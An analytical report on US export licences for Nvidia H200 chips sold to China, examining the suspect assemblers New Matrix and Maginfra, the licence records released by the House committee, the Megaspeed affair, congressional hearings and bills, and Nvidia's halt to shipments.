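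The format was still in dispute. *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the committee had arranged a sworn, transcribed interview for that date, which the Commerce Department described as a closed-door session. On 2 December, Lutnick wrote on X that he would testify in public on 17 December instead, adding, "I have nothing to hide".

The White House said that Lutnick would address national security and export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Those topics are broad enough to include the H200 licences. But Scott's orders to preserve documents cover Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro, which suggests that smuggling will take up most of the hearing. A senator would probably have to ask about New Matrix by name to get an answer.

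In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former Commerce officials also criticised how Lutnick runs the department, describing "chaos" and "micromanaging", and alleged that it had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. A badly run department is more likely to miss an empty office, but their allegations concern smuggling rather than sales to approved buyers, and some of them may have grievances. According to Semblen, Reuters reported on 12 November that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out, while a White House official insisted that Trump had "complete confidence" in him.

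### What happened to the licences

Semblen's timeline draws on 179 articles and posts published since 7 November, and as of 3 December it listed no revocation, suspension or re-examination of an H200 licence. This is only modest evidence that BIS left the licences alone, because BIS does not have to announce a revocation and a timeline of the main events could easily miss a quiet decision about one small company.

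The Maginfra case also suggests that BIS did not review the licence after doubts about the buyer became public. The Times published its doubts about Maginfra in September, so BIS had about two months to look into them before the New Matrix article appeared. In November the Times still counted Maginfra among the approved companies, and the BIS reply reported by Times of AI did not mention a review of its licence. BIS may have carried out a review, but if so, it didn't disclose it when it had an easy opportunity.

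The Commerce Department did act against other companies. On 24 November, it added Megaspeed and six related entities to the Entity List over concerns that they had diverted advanced AI chips to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). It also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Semblen. The additions came out of the Megaspeed affair and did not include New Matrix or Maginfra. The November rule also came out of the affair, at least in its timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.

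The Apex listing is indirectly relevant to the H200 licences because Alibaba is an approved buyer. However, Alibaba itself is not on the Entity List, and the suspended affiliates rule would not extend a subsidiary's restrictions to its parent even if it were in force. Alibaba can therefore probably keep its approval as long as Apex has no part in the transaction and no access to the chips.

BIS may have been in no hurry to revoke the licence because doing so would have little immediate effect. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia while Huang was out of the job, told investors that the company had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China, Stanciuc reports. Revocation also can't retrieve any chips that an assembler received earlier. It would matter if sales resumed, because New Matrix could otherwise receive chips under its existing approval.

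Semblen's timeline lists no inquiry by the Commerce Department's inspector general, the internal watchdog that could read the licence files and interview the officials who handled them. The known criminal investigations are about smuggling. Commerce opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and the Justice Department later took the lead. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia has received subpoenas as a witness in criminal cases about possible smuggling to China but is not the focus of them.

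Senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened their own investigation on 12 November, after Huang resigned. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* describes the investigation as covering the administration's recent dealings with Nvidia. The investigation concerns the H200, but in their letter to Lutnick the Democrats objected to the 25% duty as an unconstitutional export tax, which is a separate matter from whether BIS knew who New Matrix was.

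## How many chips were approved, and how many were shipped?

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, including 579,868 H200s. None had shipped by then. In the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China, probably between 65,000 and 120,000 of them. Reuters has reported a far larger number in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales.

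The approval figures come from licence records that Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. The release partly responded to the Times's reporting, since the committee highlighted New Matrix and Maginfra and cited public reports about them. But most of the material concerns H200 licensing in general, and it came out while the Megaspeed affair was putting pressure on everyone involved in chip exports.

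### Mast's power to publish the records

A company applying for a licence tells the government who its customers are and how much they want to buy, which it would rather not share with competitors. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, this information stays private unless the commerce secretary or the under secretary who runs the bureau approves its release.

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act protects licence data from disclosure, but the Bureau of Industry and Security provides the data on request to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee, as the bureau's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains. The committee can then publish the data if it finds that withholding them would be contrary to the national interest. According to the press release, Mast exercised "his authorities",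 but Inquisitr reports that the committee's members voted that day to publish.

Mast justified publishing the records by citing their contents. The House Foreign Affairs Committee pointed to approvals for companies the Pentagon considers military and to Nvidia's requests to work with "possible chip-smuggling fronts". It called the release the most detailed in the history of the Act.

That is plausible, although the committee has done something similar before. In October 2021 it released documents on two Chinese companies on the Entity List, the telecoms group Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. In about five months, BIS had approved 113 licences worth more than $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth more than $41 billion for SMIC's, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). The new records are more detailed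 and give the number of chips for each buyer.

Congress already had much of this information. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the same committee that his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China*. So the main change in November was probably the committee's willingness to publish, rather than new information.

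### Who got what

Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That is about 26%. The totals come from a BIS summary dated 11 May, which covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's rival MI325X from December 2025 onwards.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down many of the approvals by buyer:

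| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through its subsidiary Oriental Power Holdings |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through its subsidiary Beijing Zitiao Network Technology |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Other buyers (by subtraction) | 307,868 | 0 |
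| **Total** | **579,868** | **300,000** |

The four AMD approvals account for all 300,000 AMD chips. More than half of the approved Nvidia chips, 307,868, were for buyers not in the table. According to Quartz (2026), US terms capped purchases at 75,000 chips per approved company, which implies at least five more buyers. With the five in the table, that makes at least ten, consistent with Reuters' May count of about ten approved companies.

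The cap seems to have been looser than it sounds. Tencent and ByteDance each got 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, with a subsidiary buying the AMD half. The cap applies either to each legal entity or separately to each supplier. If it applies to each entity, a large group could get around it by applying through more subsidiaries.

The cap is probably also a large part of the reason BIS approved only a quarter of the chips, since seven of the nine approvals in the table are for exactly 75,000. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the policy, Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. By May, BIS had accepted Tencent as a buyer but cut the quantity by five-sixths, to 75,000. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, instead took the ratio as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly", Inquisitr reports.

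The 26% figure is therefore weak evidence about vetting, because a bureau that approved every buyer but capped each at 75,000 chips could produce a similar number. The 2.56 million chips that BIS had not approved may also include chips in applications still pending in May. The number of buyers BIS refused outright would be a much better test, and a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had also received information on denials.

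### Buyers on the Pentagon list

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon list. Together they got approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Their share of H200s alone is 197,000 out of 579,868, or 34%.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30% of the chips "sent to China", and doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review. His percentage is right for approvals, but the chips had not been sent when BIS drew up the summary.

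The dates weaken his criticism further. Tencent has been on the Pentagon list since January 2025, so officials knew it was listed when they approved its 150,000 chips (17% of the total). The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after BIS had approved their 122,000 chips, though the Pentagon may already have been looking at them in the spring.

None of the four approvals broke the January rule, because being on the Pentagon list does not bar exports.

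### New Matrix and Maginfra in the applications

New Matrix, Maginfra and Aivres (Inspur's former California business) each appear on multiple Nvidia applications, according to the committee's summary as relayed by J News Network. The summary cites public reports that raised questions about the risk of diversion at all three.

The only reported role for New Matrix and Maginfra is the one the Times described, assembling servers for another customer. This would explain why accounts of the records give chip totals for Tencent or BYD but not for the two assemblers, since the chips would count towards the customer's total. If New Matrix built all the servers for one customer with a full allowance, it would handle 75,000 chips, enough for 9,375 eight-chip servers. That is the most it could handle for a single customer, and the real number could be far smaller.

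Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang are not among the companies the committee singled out. They could be among the buyers of the other 307,868 H200s, or BIS may have cleared them after 11 May.

Mast went further than his committee's documents, saying of New Matrix and Maginfra, "Both are fake companies." His remark is not a government finding, and the evidence for it is still the empty offices and the links to listed firms. He was more careful about the licences, saying it would be a tremendous concern "if BIS approved the sale of these chips to these firms". The committee's release likewise describes requests by Nvidia rather than approvals. The evidence that the two companies were cleared comes mainly from the Times's reporting.

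The records add two details to the case. New Matrix dates from around June 2025, so if BIS had received all the applications naming it by 11 May, Nvidia proposed it as a buyer when it was less than a year old. Nvidia and AMD also rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Since Alibaba and a start-up with no visible staff got the same rating, the ratings can't have helped officials decide which buyers to look at more closely.

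Aivres's appearance also bears on the suspicion about Maginfra. The Times's earlier report had not tied Aivres to H200 licences, and this new link makes it a little more plausible that Inspur was looking for a way into the licensed trade. The evidence would be much stronger if Aivres and Maginfra appeared on the same application or were due to serve the same customer.

### From approval to shipment

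The BIS tables mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped", which fits other accounts from the time. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the committee on 24 February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In May, Reuters reported that no deliveries had taken place.

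Shipments had begun by mid-July, when Kessler called them "very few". Approvals kept growing. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had just received permission to buy Nvidia and AMD chips. The May total therefore undercounts what BIS had approved by November.

AiSeek notes that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Beijing's import licences in August, but James reported that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

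Sales then jumped to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Nvidia. This is consistent with the "not shipped" entries, which show the status more than five months before the quarter ended.

Nvidia reported its total in dollars, so estimating the number of chips requires a price per chip. Particle News (2026), an automated news summary, put the initial authorised sales at roughly $15 billion to $20 billion. If that estimate assumes ten buyers with 75,000 chips each, it implies a price of $20,000 to $27,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion total would buy 90,000 to 120,000 chips.

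Street prices give a rough check. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. The year-earlier price comes to around 250,000 yuan (about $36,000) per chip, including the rest of the server and the seller's margin. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. Nvidia presumably charges less for a bare chip, so the true number is more likely to be near the top of the range.

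Either way, Nvidia had probably sold only a fifth or less of the H200s approved by May.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The same Reuters story reported that about 600,000 H200s were being stored in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed large-scale imports. Two people familiar with the matter gave the figure. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

A stock of this size would not necessarily exceed the US limits. It is slightly more than the 579,868 H200s approved by May, but later approvals cover the difference. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so sending the chips there would require licences, and the US government would count them as shipped even though they had not entered the mainland.

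The $2.4 billion is too little to have paid for those 600,000 chips. Nvidia would have had to charge $4,000 for each, a small fraction of any plausible price. At $20,000 or more each, the chips would be worth at least $12 billion.

Earlier sales can't account for the missing $9.6 billion. According to Quaggin's report of Kessler's testimony, only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong by mid-July. For $9.6 billion to be less than 1% of one quarter's data-centre revenue, that revenue would have to be nearly $1 trillion. Nvidia could in principle have sold the rest between 25 October and 6 November, when Reuters published its story, but it would be odd for it to sell four times as much in under two weeks as in the previous three months, while Beijing was holding up imports.

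One of two better explanations is that Nvidia may have moved chips to Hong Kong without yet selling them. A company books revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer, so chips that Nvidia still owned in a warehouse would appear in its inventory rather than its sales, and several hundred thousand H200s would be a very large entry.

The Reuters figure may also be wrong, or may count something else, such as chips that buyers had ordered or that Nvidia had set aside for them. According to Inquisitr, Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that it had made only "limited shipments" under the H200 programme. "Limited" would be a strange way to describe 600,000 chips, which is more than BIS had approved for Nvidia by May.

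I trust the revenue figure more because Nvidia reports it to investors and can face legal action if it is false, whereas the Hong Kong figure depends on two anonymous sources. The two figures are consistent only if most of the stock was unsold, which nobody has confirmed.

US customs records could help settle how many chips were shipped, because the 25% import duty is due whether or not Nvidia has completed a sale. The duty would be at least $3 billion on 600,000 chips and about $600 million on $2.4 billion of chips.

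Far fewer chips had reached the mainland. One of Reuters' sources said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had also come through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Those small numbers limit how many licensed chips New Matrix or Maginfra could have handled in China so far. They also make each chip more tempting to divert. A single server sells for more than 6 million yuan, so an assembler that kept back a hundred could have sold them for over 600 million yuan.

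## What did Congress do?

Five days after the Times published its report, two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, cited it in a letter to Howard Lutnick. The Republican Brian Mast raised New Matrix and Maginfra when he released the licence records on 19 November. The Megaspeed affair prompted most of what Congress did about Nvidia in those weeks, including two long sessions with Jensen Huang in early December.

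By 7 December Congress had not changed H200 licensing. Its leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, but the main provision, a ban covering Blackwell-class chips, would not affect the H200.

### The letters to Lutnick

Wyden and Neal are the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees. In their letter of 12 November, they complained that the Commerce Department had approved sales to "cutout" companies "with no physical presence at their listed addresses" (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They also saw "a profound lack of due diligence" in how the department approved Chinese buyers. They cited the Times's article in a footnote but didn't name New Matrix or Maginfra.

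In espionage, a cutout is a go-between who hides one party from another, so the two Democrats stated as fact what the Times's analysts only suspected. Their complaint about due diligence is stronger because it doesn't depend on New Matrix being a front.

The empty offices were a supporting point in the letter. Wyden and Neal wrote that their inquiry followed reports of possible Chinese intelligence ties to Huang, and they gave more space to the 25% duty, probably because their committees handle taxes and tariffs. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees handle export controls.

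They asked Lutnick to preserve all records on Nvidia's licence applications, on the duty, and on the department's contacts with Nvidia. He did not have to hand anything over or explain how New Matrix was approved, and minority members can't normally issue subpoenas on their own. But Democrats take control of both chambers within weeks (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*). Wyden and Neal would then be in line to chair their committees, and could try to subpoena the files that would show whether Nvidia's application disclosed New Matrix's tie to Wise Road.

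Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons also wrote to Lutnick that week, on 11 November, in response to the reported spying operation more than to the Times's finding. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on chip exports to China. Much of their list concerns Megaspeed and Huang's dealings with officials, but the request also covers "licensing decisions" and "interagency deliberations", which would include the New Matrix file. Those records could also be used to check The Information's later report that Jeffrey Kessler told staff to approve H200 exports over other departments' objections.

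Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote on 16 November that the department had let advanced chips "flow through companies with ties to" China. This could describe New Matrix, but the failures she listed mainly involved Megaspeed and Chinese companies using American chips in other countries, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

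Given the order of events, the New Matrix article probably prompted little of this. The Times first reported the suspected spy plot around Huang on 29 October, nine days before it wrote about New Matrix. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats already pressing Trump over AI export controls in September, when he met Xi Jinping.

Among Republicans, Mast criticised the two companies most strongly, calling them "fake". His colleagues mostly criticised the Commerce Department over Megaspeed. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CBS on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" there, Mollman reports. Other lawmakers have suggested withholding the department's funding, removing Lutnick from office, or taking away his authority over export controls. Whatever the motive, taking away that authority would mean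 someone else decided the H200 licences.

### Huang's interview in the House

Huang gave his closed interview on 1 December, as scheduled, testifying under oath before the chairmen and senior Democrats of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The session lasted nearly 11 hours according to *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026), or nearly 12 according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, released the 253-page transcript three days later.

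In their summaries of the interview, the committees highlighted questions about Megaspeed, smuggling and Chinese espionage. Neither mentioned New Matrix or Maginfra. Huang could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold to the company, or why it had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

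Some of his answers do bear on the licensed buyers. Huang testified that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. On the military uses of Nvidia's chips, including by its own customers, he said that he would defer to the US government. He was not aware that the Chinese military used them. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) also has him accepting that advanced chip sales need strong licensing rules, and saying that he would sell to a company involved in a genocide if the sale was legal. (These are the Republican chairmen's paraphrases, and they chose them to make a case against him.)

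Huang's deference to the government is awkward for the H200 programme because the government relies heavily on what Nvidia certifies about its buyers. If each relies on the other to catch a bad buyer, an assembler with an empty office could be approved without anyone visiting it.

That may be unfair to Nvidia's compliance staff, who could have looked into New Matrix without Huang knowing. The chief executive of such a large company would not normally vet a server assembler himself. Teter is the better witness on this, and Mast's committee had arranged to interview him the next day.

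According to Stanciuc, Huang said in his opening statement that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. He also told the committees that he did not deny the reports of chip smuggling. In 2025, when not under oath, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Mast and Moolenaar accused Huang of "willful blindness" and called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

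### The Senate hearing

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public for just over three hours on 3 December. He had turned down an earlier invitation to a public hearing on AI on 11 June, as Warren complained in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026).

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened by listing ways companies get around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access to chips abroad (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Chinese company that gets its chips with a US licence fits none of these. Scott added that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Taken literally, this would end the H200 trade, which the administration openly permits, but the context suggests he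 meant diverted chips.

Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, put more of the blame on the government. She asked why it had let Huang put national security at risk, and accused him of lying to the public and investors to justify his sales to China.

According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang admitted to Scott that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and said it was working to strengthen its safeguards. The statement about safeguards was the closest he reportedly came to a promise, and it did not specifically concern the approved Chinese buyers.

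According to Hendrix, the senators asked about smuggled chips, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) gives a similar list and adds Huang's relationship with Trump. Licensed buyers were not one of the main subjects, though a senator may have asked about one during the three hours of testimony.

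Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on 17 December, Mollman and Feldman report. A Republican senator also wants the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The equivalent letters about the H200 would show whether officials ever questioned New Matrix's place in an application. Wyden and Neal have asked Lutnick to keep the H200 letters, but there is no report that anyone has demanded to see them.

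### The chip bills

Lawmakers were pushing at least four bills on chip exports by mid-November, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). They would do quite different things, and most would have little effect on a licence like the one involving New Matrix:

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a licence involving New Matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
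| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; Mast's original version also lets Congress block individual licences | None from the ban; the power to block could stop the licence |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling | BIS could still approve it, but Nvidia would have to track the chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet | Little, since an assembler doesn't need to rent out computing power |
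| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to match US limits on chipmaking equipment | None |

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, before the scandal and soon after Trump announced the H200 policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the next month by 42 votes to 2. David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post that described it as a plot to undermine the president's authority. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads the effort in the Senate.

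In early December the bill's supporters nearly got it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export control bills, and Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on the day of Huang's hearing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, names the AI OVERWATCH Act as the centrepiece.

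The Chip Security Act, which Cotton sponsors in the Senate, is probably another of the three. Banks said that Cotton, Ricketts and Dave McCormick also had legislation in the defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The industry has been the main opponent of tracking, and Nvidia has argued against mandatory controls built into its chips.

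A bill can still fail after an agreement to include it. In December 2025 congressional leaders dropped another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the final defence bill, although the Senate had passed it as part of its own version. On 6 December, Banks was still urging the Senate to act. If the bills do not pass this year, they will expire with the current Congress in January and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats have criticised the H200 sales at least as strongly as Republicans have, so a new attempt might produce a stricter bill.

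The 18-month ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act would also change less than it seems to. Nvidia is already barred from selling Blackwell chips to China, and Trump suggested in November that this would not change for at least two years. The ban would expire before then, so its main effect would be to stop him from allowing sales sooner, for instance as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

The Megaspeed affair improved the bills' prospects. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said on 12 November that Congress was moving towards consensus on limiting chip exports to China, and Reuters linked this to the spy scandal. International Business Times' *Bipartisan Efforts To Restrict Chinese Access To Advanced AI Tech* (2026) gave the same explanation three days later. Banks credited the Senate hearing, which he said had "made the case" for passing the legislation now.

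None of these accounts attributes the change to New Matrix or Maginfra. The article may have helped Mast argue that the Commerce Department needs supervision, but a bill written in response to it would have dealt with who may receive an H200. A scandal about Blackwell chips moved the bills forward, so it isn't surprising that the leading one would ban those chips.

Banks also claimed public support, saying that over 60% of Americans oppose sending China the "highest-end chips". But in the Ronald Reagan Institute survey he was referring to, 57% favoured strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them. His figure seems to come from another question, on which 64% wanted chip policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI. Neither result is much evidence of what Americans think about selling China the older H200.

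### Should Congress be able to block a licence?

The congressional veto is the part of Mast's bill that would matter most for a company like New Matrix. The Commerce Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before a licence for advanced chips took effect. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence by passing a joint resolution in both chambers. The procedure is modelled on the one for major arms sales. The final text of the defence bill was still unpublished in early December, so it was unclear whether the veto had been kept.

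The best argument for a veto is that the president has authority over every existing check. Other departments can object to a licence, but Trump decides the final appeal, and his government also collects a duty on the chips. Members of Congress at least don't work for him, and some of them have a strong political interest in finding a bad buyer. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong make a broader case for legislation in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

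Opponents can reply that licensing is a job for specialists. A committee has a small staff and no officers in Beijing to visit buyers, and its members might vote on whether a company sounds Chinese and alarming instead of on the evidence. Alibaba would be an easier target than an unknown assembler. Public votes on named Chinese companies could also complicate any negotiations between the president and Xi. Nvidia can lobby senators as well as officials. Huang's private dinner with Senate Republicans, the subject of Warren's statement, is a small example.

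The objection about workload is weaker. BIS had approved 21 applications by 11 May, or about one a week. A committee could read that many, and another 30 days would have made little difference because most of the chips were already delayed for months pending Beijing's permission.

More seriously, Congress's veto would hardly ever succeed. The president can veto the joint resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress can't avoid this step, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it may not cancel executive decisions without sending the measure to the president. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In 2019 both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. A president who wants to sell H200s would presumably veto a resolution blocking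 the sale.

The requirement to notify Congress would probably be more useful than the vote. Lawmakers would learn who was involved in a sale before the chips left the country. Officials who knew that a hostile committee would read the file might also be quicker to order a check on a company founded only months earlier.

Congress seems to have made little use of the confidential list of H200 applications it had by July. No one in Congress is publicly known to have questioned Maginfra before the Times did in September, or New Matrix before November. Confidentiality may have kept members quiet, and the list may have named only the final buyers, not the assemblers. A notification rule would have to cover every company that handles the chips, or the notice would leave out New Matrix.

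## What did Nvidia say and do?

Nvidia responded to the Times with an argument about what the Chinese military would want, but did not explain how it had checked New Matrix. Ten days after the article, the company said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. It also set up a board committee on national security and announced a compliance programme, both as a result of the Megaspeed affair. The programme includes risk reviews of customers, which could identify a company like New Matrix if Nvidia also reviews the firms that assemble servers.

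### The reply to the Times

John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, told the Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology", according to Times of AI. He added that China had strictly limited H200 imports in favour of domestic chips.

His first point is reasonable. A military that might one day fight the United States would be unwise to rely on chips that Washington can cut off. But it could buy a few thousand for research without relying on them, and those chips would keep working if the supply stopped. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) described an analysis by Wirescreen, a software platform, of six years of procurement records. The records suggest that the People's Liberation Army openly tried to acquire restricted American technology, and Wirescreen found that it had stepped up its efforts to get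 AI chips. Procurement records show what a buyer wanted, not what it received, so they don't prove that China's military depends on Nvidia, but they do suggest that parts of it thought the chips were worth buying.

Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, takes the military risk more seriously than Rizzo. He thinks advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).

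Even if Rizzo is right about the military, a sale could still break the January rule, which also bars every company on the Entity List, whatever it does with the chips. If Maginfra passed its servers to Inspur, Nvidia's certification that no listed company was involved would be false, even if Inspur then sold the servers to a bank.

Rizzo's point about imports is relevant to the scale of the problem. Beijing let in the first H200s only in August, and only case by case, as James reported, so neither assembler can have handled many inside China. But China set these limits and could change them at any time, and its customs officers have no reason to care whether an importer has ties to a company on an American blacklist.

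As the exporter, Nvidia has its own duty to know its customers, which neither point addresses. Under BIS's general guidance, exporters should treat a customer with little or no business background as a warning sign and make enquiries before going ahead. New Matrix fits that description well, but Nvidia still rated the risk of diversion "low", as it did in every application.

A useful reply would have covered whether anyone from Nvidia had seen New Matrix's workshop, what Nvidia knew about the owners, and who chose New Matrix. A Chinese internet company may well pick its own server maker and give the name to Nvidia. That would help explain how an unknown firm got into the application, though Nvidia would still have had to check it.

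Nvidia was freer than BIS to discuss this, because the confidentiality law doesn't stop a company from talking about its own application. Contracts with customers may have kept Nvidia from saying more. Rizzo may also have said more than the Times quoted, since newspapers rarely print a spokesman's whole statement.

### The Megaspeed affair

According to *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), Jensen Huang admitted in early November to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive and alleged Chinese spy, and Nvidia said it had begun an independent investigation. The Information alleged that the relationship had helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach China, including some under export restrictions. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and finance chief Colette Kress became interim chief executive. The board reinstated him before the end of the month.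 He maintains that Nvidia complied with the export rules.

### The halt to H200 shipments

Kress told analysts on a 17 November earnings call that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and that its forecast did not include any. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Her wording covers the weaker H20 as well as the H200, since both are Hopper chips.

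The New Matrix article probably didn't cause the halt. Kress is not reported to have said when shipments stopped, so they may have stopped before the article came out. If Nvidia had been worried about the two assemblers, it could have dropped them and kept supplying Tencent and ByteDance. The company also isn't known to have suspended anything in September, when the Times published its doubts about Maginfra.

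Beijing's import limits are a better explanation. Reuters had reported that a large stock of chips was already waiting in Hong Kong, so Nvidia would have had little reason to send more. But Beijing was also restricting imports in the quarter to 25 October, and Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in that quarter.

Nvidia faced newer pressure from the Megaspeed affair. Kress spoke five days after Huang resigned, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was waiting for Nvidia to answer questions about its chips in China. The board announced its national security committee the same day. Harvey Jones, the board's new chairman, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

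Both pressures may have played a part. Nvidia was under suspicion over China, and Beijing was already limiting its sales there, so giving them up would have meant losing less business than the American licences allowed. This is a guess, because nobody at Nvidia has publicly given a reason.

The halt was probably still in place after Huang came back. As of 4 December, there were no reports that Nvidia had resumed shipments, but also none that Huang had confirmed Kress's statement. Huang is the person at Nvidia most likely to want the trade back, since, according to Reuters, Washington eased its H200 policy after he had lobbied for months.

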